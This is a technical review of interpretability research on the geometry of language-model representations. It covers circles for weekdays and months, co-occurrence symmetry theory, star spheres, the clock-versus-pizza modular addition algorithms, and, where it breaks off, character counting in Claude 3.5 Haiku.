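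The researchers measured the same effect by making tiny changes at layer 2 and recording how strongly the late layers responded. For changes along the ring, the response was 3.7 times as strong between days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Earlier work suggests that activations from normal text lie where responses are weak, though the researchers say this is not firmly established. If it is true, activations in the gaps between days would be unnatural. The output names of the weekdays amplify the pattern, but it remained when the researchers excluded them.

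Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered in natural text, which left open whether they filled the gaps between days. To find the cause of the scatter, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved all seven days together, without rotating the ring. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the scatter from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23 and revealed seven separate clusters. Discrete clusters are likely for a concept with only seven values, so the result may not extend to concepts such as colour.

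### In what sense a circle is linear

An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues started a dispute about whether the circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah attributed the confusion to his own team's definition, which combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second claim more important. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature's vector scales up as the feature becomes more intense.

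A feature represented as a circle can still be added to other features and scaled. Each point on the circle lies on a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along the ray makes the feature more intense without changing its meaning. Changing the meaning, such as from Monday to Tuesday, changes the angle. A probe for Monday alone still works, because Monday still has a direction. Olah writes that if features could not be added and scaled, researchers would have to reconsider much of their approach, including how they interpret a network's weights. Allowing features to have several dimensions requires much smaller changes to that approach.

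Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. In the published version, they agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised hypothesis writes an activation as

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is an irreducible feature with one or a few dimensions, each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace, and the subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every fᵢ is a single number. They also prove that there is still room for exponentially many such subspaces, although the number they can guarantee falls as the subspaces get larger.

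The measurements fit Olah's description quite well. Intensity sets the radius of the cone in GPT-2, Mistral's answers depend on the angle, and uncertainty moves activations inwards along a ray. It is still unclear whether the weekdays are one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features whose directions happen to lie in a ring. Olah proposed continuity as a test, with the example of "midnight on Tuesday" falling between Tuesday and Wednesday. The later evidence favours seven features on that test. But a list of seven separate features would omit their order, which is the most surprising part of the finding.

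### The circle and the five tests

Chance is again harder to rule out for the days than for the months. Engels and colleagues could choose from six plots per cluster in GPT-2, and seven points without any structure would appear in calendar order in one of them about once in 60 tries. Unlike the circle of years, the weekday circle is still well supported, because it also appears in other models and with other methods. SAEs trained on general text and PCA on arithmetic prompts both show it in Mistral, and Feucht and colleagues recovered it in Llama 3.1 8B.

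The intervention came closer to a prediction than the discovery of the circle, which was not one. For Wednesday, the intervention inserted an ideal point computed from the formula, two sevenths of the way around the circle, and the models responded to it much as they did to a real activation.

The experiments give strong causal evidence that the model uses the circle to identify the day, but weaker evidence that it uses the circular order. Editing the circle usually worked better than replacing the five leading principal components, but the comparison is uneven. The circle edit also replaced the rest of the activation with its average, while the component edit left the rest in place, including any backup copies of the old day. A more useful baseline would be a probe trained on the days in scrambled order. If its edits worked equally well, that would suggest the model does not rely on the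 order of the days on the circle at that point.

A table of seven average activations, one for each day, is a simpler alternative to the circle. When the steering method of Gupta and colleagues moves from one day to another, it amounts to adding the difference between their averages, so changing Monday into Thursday does not require the curve between them. The circle is more compact, since it needs two numbers where seven separate averages can span six dimensions, and it records which days are neighbours. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports that when Llama 3.1 8B answers a weekday question, the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to the days on either side, so the output probabilities also form a loop.

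## Why circles arise: symmetry in word statistics

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but cannot calculate with them, and word embeddings arrange the months in a circle without doing any calculation. Karkada and colleagues trace such circles to how often the names of the months appear near one another in the training text. They prove this for word embeddings and then check whether it holds for language models.

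### From word counts to vectors

Embedding algorithms such as word2vec learn one vector per word from a single statistic: how often each pair of words occurs close together. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of such a co-occurrence and Pᵢ the frequency of word i. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence table measures how far each pair departs from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

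An entry is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Karkada showed in earlier work that word2vec approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best reproduce this table in the dimensions available. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one of the table's leading eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's magnitude. Anyone who has the table can therefore work out the shape of the vectors without training a model.

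The argument also depends on a symmetry in the text. The entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues checked this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and found that the entries closely followed a single curve, except those pairing a month with itself.

### The twelve months

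Number the months from 0 to 11 and let C(d) be the entry for two months d apart. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Like any table in which similarity depends only on the number of steps around a ring, it has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue for the waves with k cycles per year is

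λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

where the sum runs over d from 0 to 11. Up to a common factor, the coordinates of month j are therefore

√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …

and the first two place the months on a circle in calendar order. PCA can produce waves from smooth data that contain none, but here the vectors themselves consist of waves, and PCA only turns them to face the reader.

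The symmetry guarantees waves but not that the yearly wave is the largest. That depends on how quickly C falls with the interval. On Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential, with a width σ. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2, so σ = 1 means six months. They also add up the contributions of this January, the next one, the last one and so on. For many equally spaced dates, the variance of a component with n cycles per year is then proportional to

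aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

If σ is 1, the second harmonic (two cycles per year) has (1 + π²)/(1 + 4π²) = 27% of the variance of the first. For exactly twelve months, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q cos(2πn/12) + q²) with q = e^(−1/(6σ)), which raises the figure to 29%:

| Cycles per year | Variance of one component, relative to the first | Share of total variance, all components of this frequency |
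|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 61% |
| 2 | 29% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% |
| 4 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 8% | 5% |
| 6 | 7% | 2% |

So even in the ideal case, the plane of the circle accounts for only about three fifths of the months' variance. The third component rises and falls twice a year, by about half the circle's radius, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. With a much narrower σ of 0.1, the second harmonic would have 84% of the first one's variance, and the circle would hardly stand out.

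### Years and ripples

Years have an order but no cycle. If the similarity of two years falls exponentially with the gap Δ between them, the squared distance between their vectors is

Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ = 2(1 − e^(−Δ/σ))

which is close to 2Δ/σ for small gaps. Quadrupling the gap therefore only doubles the distance. On a straight line it would quadruple the distance, so the years have to lie on a curve that keeps turning into new dimensions. These turns are the ripples that interpretability researchers have seen in the representations of years and numbers.

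The principal components are again waves, but the ends of the sequence shift their frequencies. With σ = 1 and a sequence of length 2, the first three components complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles, and the second and third have 43% and 20% as much variance as the first. Plotted together, the first two form an open arch, and the later ones add the ripples. With σ = 2, the formula gives the same two leading waves that Diaconis and colleagues derived for the horseshoe formed by members of Congress. They chose distances that level off, whereas here the levelling-off is in the vectors that the algorithm learns.

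*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a Claude Haiku model counts characters, gives another explanation for ripples. If points on a ring are similar only to their near neighbours, representing them takes many dimensions. Projecting them into a few dimensions removes the highest-frequency components, which makes the similarities between points oscillate.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year, or a city's latitude and longitude, from a small number of components. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and adding waves improves the fit. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components the unexplained share of the variance falls at least as fast as 1/r for a sequence and 1/√r for a map, if slower waves have more variance. In probes for the years 1900 to 2020 on Wikipedia embeddings, the error fell at the predicted rate.

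### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts such as "The month of the year is April". In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve. When the team treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of the 365 dates traced the predicted Lissajous curves. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on distance.

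This agreement is presented mainly in plots. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes because its simple version assumes the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive.

The shape changes where the symmetry fails. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles discuss. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. Tokenization also affects the shape. Gemma 2 2B tokenizes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another.

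In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how well the predicted geometry fits the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. With perfect symmetry, the eigenvalues would come in equal pairs. The measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly wave and 0.88 and 0.76 for the half-yearly wave, so the symmetry is only approximate. The half-yearly wave has 44% of the yearly wave's variance, more than in the worked example, as it would if similarity fell off faster. The predicted and actual positions of the months still had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the team shuffled the labels. The 0.96 result included only the 16% of uses of "may" that looked like the month. With all uses included, the similarity was 0.90.

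### Removing the months from each other's company

Months can form a circle in the embeddings even when the data on how often they appear together is removed. Karkada and colleagues simulated deleting every sentence that contains two months by setting the table's entry for each pair of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then computed, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the erased co-occurrences. Deleting the actual sentences would be a slightly harsher test, since it would also remove some links between months and other words.

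Those other words are the explanation. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year t, which the text need not mention. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the interval between their peaks. The months are then just twelve rows of a much larger circulant table. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while zeroing the 144 month entries changes the table by a fixed amount, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely move. Embeddings with fewer dimensions than words keep only the leading eigenvectors, which fill in the missing entries.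 In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with one dimension per word would reproduce the zeros too, and the circle would be lost.

To test this, the team built a table from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words as helpers, again without month pairs. The months came out in order, but they did not when the team used the number words "one" to "seventeen" as helpers instead. With more helpers, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number. The team chose the seasonal words for how strongly their vectors followed the calendar, so the result shows that such words are sufficient but is little evidence of how common they are. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

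### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by one place is one kind of symmetry. Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any group of moves that leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, where a group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone. The embedding's coordinates then come from the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine the way the moves do. For shifts around a ring, the coordinates are sines and cosines.

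Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords, in 371 chorales by Bach. One symmetry operation shifts every chord by the same interval, and another swaps major and minor chords. Making the table exactly symmetric under these operations reduces it from 300 free numbers to 19, yet it still explains 82% of the variation. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The predicted positions in the leading plane had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels.

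In that plane, neighbouring chords are a fifth (seven semitones) apart, forming the circle of fifths that musicians learn. Chords one semitone apart are separated by 150 degrees. The twelve major chords have the same shift symmetry as the twelve months, but in Bach's music a chord occurs more often with the chord a fifth away than with the one a semitone away. The wave with five cycles is therefore the largest, which could not have been predicted from the symmetry alone. The same circle appears in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, though Storan and colleagues picked the layer where the symmetry was especially clear.

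Their other example is *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026), which found that language models arrange stars on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich used 188 objects (85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) and 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They predicted each object's position with a linear regression on the eight leading principal components, trained on the other objects. In six of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, the predictions were clearly better than chance, and at best they explained 65% to 85% of the variance. The median error was 12 to 21 degrees at best; for comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. A flat star chart would need a coordinate that jumps where the chart's edges meet, and they found no sign of one. Distance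 from the centre of the sphere did not track the stars' real distances, so the shape is not a three-dimensional map of space.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts that the principal components are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three slowest harmonics place the objects on a sphere, the next five bend it, and so on. The sphere is therefore only the first part of a more complicated shape, as the circle is for months. In five of the seven models, the principal components broadly followed this order. In Mistral Large 2, the best-matching three-dimensional part of the first four components had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true sky, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

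The evidence that ordinary text contains this symmetry is weaker. Storan and colleagues found it in four old stargazing guides, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they had selected these four from 24 astronomy books because their word co-occurrences correlated with positions in the sky. Wikipedia text 130 times as long showed no such correlation, partly because many star names have other meanings. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would produce a sphere as clear as the model's. A large model may well have been trained on that much.

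*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the account to hierarchies of concepts, which Karkada and colleagues had listed as unexplained.

### Circles from compression

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition and have usually treated the overlap as noise that a network keeps small or filters out. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues show that the overlap can be useful when features are correlated. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, they trained a small network to compress a list of the words present in a Wikipedia passage into 1,000 numbers and then restore the list. In the trained network, the directions for the months lie on a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur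 with. Because "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the presence of one helps the network restore the other. If a passage contains all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out.

The circle depends on the network having few dimensions. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran around a ring, the network formed a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. In the network trained on text, the months also lost their circle as the number of dimensions grew, though Roman numerals were still in order at the same size. This agrees with the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which an embedding with enough dimensions can copy the table. The months are also a second example of a calendar circle in a network that never has to calculate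 a date.

### A universal shape without an algorithm

A circle can be real, predictable and present in every model without being evidence that the models compute with it. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so finding the same circle in all of them rules out a quirk of one training run but doesn't show that any of them depends on it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has the circle of months but still does its month arithmetic in decimal.

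*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 can share a periodic pattern without letting a linear probe read a number's last digit. The vectors contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and word embedding the team examined. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text contains the same waves. The team then trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens. A linear probe could read the last digit from a transformer's vectors with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the wave with period 10 was stronger, but the probe did no better than chance. The wave shows only that the average vectors for the ten last digits differ. If the vectors for numbers with the same last digit vary more than those averages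 differ, the groups overlap and the probe cannot separate them.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text by replacing each number with one drawn at random. This preserved how common each number was but destroyed its links to the surrounding words. A transformer trained on this text still had the waves, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The waves therefore depend only on how common each number is, while the probe's ability to read the digits depends on which numbers and words occur together.

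The task can also create a shape that the co-occurrences do not contain. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the input, yet the network's vectors formed a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 22% when the team erased the vector directions that encode a city's coordinates, and was still 93% when they kept only those directions. They propose checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data, since a match suggests that it comes from compression and a mismatch suggests that it comes from the task. But even when a shape matches, the network may use it to calculate, as it might with a circle that it first learned from word statistics.

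### Context and use

The theory describes one fixed vector per word, whereas a language model's activations change with the layer and the prompt. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of months, "May" stayed off the circle in every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. The team has no theory to explain this correction. They also erased the month pairs only from the table used for word embeddings, so they did not test whether a language model would rebuild the circle in the same way.

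*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) addresses part of this gap by describing the average effect of attention on representations from layer to layer. It finds that this average is strongly correlated with word co-occurrence, which could help explain why the statistics of word pairs remain visible deep inside a transformer. It does not explain what the model does with a particular prompt, where its activations depart from the average.

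The sky sphere depends heavily on the prompt. With general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", it was weak and almost absent from the eight leading components. It was stronger with prompts that ask for a neighbouring object, where Berdnikov and Liokumovich recorded the activations just before the answer. Objects close together in the sky share many correct answers, so the sphere may partly reflect the words the model is about to produce.

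The sphere's role in the model is also unclear. Of the seven models, only gpt-oss-120b shows little sign of the sphere, but when asked directly for coordinates, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. Other models in the study that can reason before answering did about as well. A sphere with a median error of at least 12 degrees is too coarse to be the source of those answers.

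## Modular addition: circle, disc or torus

Researchers can most easily establish whether a network computes with a shape when the network is small and they can list every possible input. Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12), is such a case. With a modulus of 59, there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can run a trained network on all of them and compare its activations with a formula.

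These networks start with no knowledge of numbers. Each number is just a token, and training shows the network only which token is the answer for each pair. Many of them nevertheless learn to place the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency f, with modulus n, the number a sits at the angle

θₐ = 2πfa/n

and its coordinates are cos θₐ and sin θₐ. If f is 1, the numbers run round the circle in order. If f is 17 and the modulus is 59, each number is 17 places on from the one before. A network usually has several such circles at once, each with its own frequency.

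### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, but it answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through them, a delay known as grokking. The trained network relied on five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it adds angles, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

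On a clock face with 12 at the top of the count, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

10 is at (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is at (0, 1). The identities give (0.866, 0.5), which is again the position of 1. The network then gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

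A single circle barely separates the correct answer from the wrong ones. Modulo 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so adding the scores from several circles makes the margin much wider. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores 1.94. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

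The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network. Replacing the logits with the formula's values cut the network's loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Erasing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while erasing all the others slightly improved it.

### Adding vectors

The clock algorithm needs to multiply coordinates, which attention can do because it scales one token's vector by a weight that depends on another token. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that the network could only add the two numbers' vectors before passing the sum to the MLP. The network still learned the task, using a method they called the pizza.

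For 10 + 3, the average of the two vectors is (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. The averages of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, at either 15 or 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1. The name comes from the way the lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices.

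Zhong and colleagues checked that the MLP doubles the angle but treated it as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the doubling as numerical integration. Each neuron measures how far the average lies in some direction φ, and its activation function, a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the neuron's output then counts towards the angle 2φ. If the neurons' directions are spread evenly round the circle, their total approximates the integral

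∫ max(0, cos(ψ − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = ⅔ cos 2ψ

where ψ is the angle of the average. The sum over many neurons therefore points at twice that angle, although no neuron has multiplied one input by the other.

The pizza's weakness is that its signal depends on the distance between the two inputs. Its logits are those of the clock multiplied by |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|. This factor is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 12 + 1, which has the same answer. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their average is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line, so it does not distinguish between answers. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. Using several circles also compensates for this weakness. The network with fixed attention answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

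Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with ordinary attention tend to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed attention tend to learn the pizza algorithm. For each main circle of a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained 75%. The output's responses to small changes in each of the two inputs were 99% similar in this network and 33% similar in one with ordinary attention. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, they saw a sharp transition between the two algorithms.

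This result counted against universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar solutions. However, it covered only the networks that met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones.

### Why a disc or a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two algorithms are the same. They compared four network designs, all trained on addition modulo 59. Two were the transformers of Zhong and colleagues, one with fixed attention and one with learned attention. The other two had no attention. One added the two numbers' vectors and passed the sum to an MLP, and the other placed the vectors end to end instead of adding them.

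For each neuron, they made a 59 × 59 table of its value before the ReLU on every pair of inputs. They then grouped the neurons by main frequency, which they found with a Fourier transform, a method that splits a signal into waves. A group of 100 neurons, for example, assigns 100 numbers to each pair, so the 3,481 pairs form a cloud of points in 100 dimensions.

Their theorem predicts the shape of this cloud. It assumes that each neuron in the first layer computes

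N(a, b) = cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ are fixed for each neuron. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had found that this describes first-layer neurons well across many training settings. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the formula becomes

N(a, b) = cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

The inputs now appear only in the two brackets, which are the coordinates of the vector sum. The group's cloud is therefore a flat disc, as in the pizza, regardless of the number of neurons. If the phases vary independently, the group depends on cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately. These are the coordinates of two circles, one for each input, and all pairs of points with one from each circle form a torus. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

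Neither case allows the clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum share one point. That circle should appear only near the output.

| Shape | Where the theory predicts it | Pieces, loops and voids | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | First layer, equal phases | 1, 0, 0 | Two, with equal variance |
| Torus | First layer, independent phases | 1, 2, 1 | Four, with equal variance |
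| Circle | Near the output | 1, 1, 0 | Two, with equal variance |

### What the networks had learned

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published "clock" and "pizza" networks and plotted one frequency group from each. In both, the first two principal components held more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The design that adds vectors gave the same result. In the design that places vectors end to end, four components each held about 25% of the variance, as they would for a torus.

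The 99% figure also limits how much a neuron's two phases can differ. If their difference Δ varies randomly around zero, the share of variance outside the disc's plane is the average of sin²(Δ/2). A share below 1% means Δ is typically less than 12 degrees, or two of the 59 steps round the circle.

To see whether this was typical, the team trained 703 one-layer networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. When a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons peaked on or near the diagonal. The distributions of these peaks in the two transformers were separated by a statistical distance of 0.02 to 0.03, while each was at least 0.17 from the distribution in the end-to-end design.

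They then used persistent homology to count loops and voids in networks with one, two and three layers, training 100 of each kind. In the first layer, the two transformers and the vector-adding design mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, while the end-to-end design had those of a torus. From the second layer on, the transformers and the vector-adding design had discs or circles, while the end-to-end design changed directly from a torus to a circle.

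The Betti numbers made it possible to classify hundreds of networks without inspecting plots, but alone they would have been weak evidence. A disc and a shapeless blob both have one piece and no loops or voids, and other shapes share the Betti numbers of a torus. The algebra had already narrowed the candidates to a few exact shapes, and PCA and the phases could distinguish the disc from the torus without topology.

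The topological method also mistook rings for discs in some networks' outputs. Every reported disc that the team checked by hand was a ring whose hole was too small for the method to detect. The pizza formula may explain why the holes are so small. Its factor ranges from 0.027 to 1, so a hole's radius could be under 3% of the ring's.

How much of the original distinction survives depends on what counts as an algorithm. The torus is the two input circles taken together, so any first layer that combines them linearly produces a torus or a flattened version of one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all four designs as different routes for the same map from torus to circle, which is accurate but quite general. They also find, more specifically, that learned attention does little of the multiplication the clock requires and that the ReLUs do most of it.

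Learned attention does multiply a little, since a few neurons in those transformers contain a term that depends directly on a + b. Zhong and colleagues' two measures still partly separate the transformers, though neither does so reliably. The evidence therefore favours a difference of degree over two distinct algorithms.

Some common tests cannot distinguish the clock from the pizza. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trains networks on modular arithmetic in several artificial languages and removes everything from the MLP's activations except their average and five waves. This test can confirm that a network relies on the waves, but the clock and the pizza both produce waves in a + b at that stage.

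### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models also use circles for ordinary addition, where sums do not wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted each number's activation with a straight line plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is the number of steps in one full turn, so the circle of period 10 encodes the last digit. They call this nine-coordinate combination a helix.

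In GPT-J, researchers took a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with one from a helix fitted to the model's number activations, using the point for the right number. The correct answer's logit rose by 7.2 in the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the real activation, 6.1 for its leading nine principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no comparable effect, so the order matters. The weekday experiments did not test this. The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it is probably not the model's only representation of numbers.

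Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In some layers, a nine-coordinate helix for a + b captured more of the information GPT-J needed at the last token of its prompt than 27 principal components did. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices of a and b. The pizza algorithm would also produce a helix for a + b, so their evidence for the clock in particular is weak.

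Llama can multiply without attention, because each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. Feucht and colleagues found that in about 17 of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, one reading depends on the month, weekday or hour and the other depends on the number to be added. For plain sums, both readings depend on both numbers. The neurons are grouped by period, as in the small networks, and each group's outputs add up to a vector whose direction represents the sum. When the team switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy on plain sums fell only from 95% to 86%.

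Short periods make the answer more precise, as extra frequencies do in modular addition. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100 but opposite each other on the circle of period 2. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. There are fewer than five neurons per period on average, too few for a statistical study of phases like the one on the small networks.

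The split between MLPs and attention may also vary between models. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, describes a 2024 study of GPT-2 XL in which the MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer and attention computed the modular part. In GPT-J, the MLPs do most of both computations.

### Where ordinary addition becomes modular

The way a model splits numbers into tokens can turn ordinary addition into modular addition. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is the sum of the matching blocks and any carry from the right, modulo 1,000. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and linear probes could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number vectors. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the addition was no longer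 modular, the vectors varied from run to run, and the probes did little better than chance.

The number base also affects which remainders are readable. In base 15, these were the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. These networks were never trained on ordinary text, so the pattern comes from the task rather than from word statistics.

Separate circles do not easily account for carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that for each digit, the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which gives a carry of 1. If the potential is close to a whole number, a small error can change the carry and make the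 digit wrong by one.

UMAP plots of the last layer show ten clusters, one for each output digit, divided further by carry. Wrong answers tend to lie between clusters. The last layer has to determine the next digit, so the ten clusters are unsurprising, and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between them. The errors are better evidence because, as predicted, they are most common when the carry potential is near a whole number. Wen and colleagues also trained separate probes to read the column's sum and the carry potential. Combining the two readings corrected many of the model's wrong digits, so the activations often contained the right components even when the output was wrong.

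## Curved number lines and the sparse features that cover them

A network can place digits and remainders on circles because they repeat, but other quantities only grow, such as the number of characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, traces this count through Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the layers that compute it to the decision to start a new line.

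### Deciding when to break a line

Language models train on many documents with a fixed line width, such as emails, source code and court rulings. To continue one correctly, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see whether it fits, but the model receives only tokens, which are not labeled with their length. In the study's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model breaks the line. When the word is "tin" instead, it fits and the model writes it on the current line.

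The Anthropic team rewrapped a collection of prose at widths of 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width by the third line. The team then averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve that looked much like a helix in the first three principal components, and six components captured 95% of their variance.

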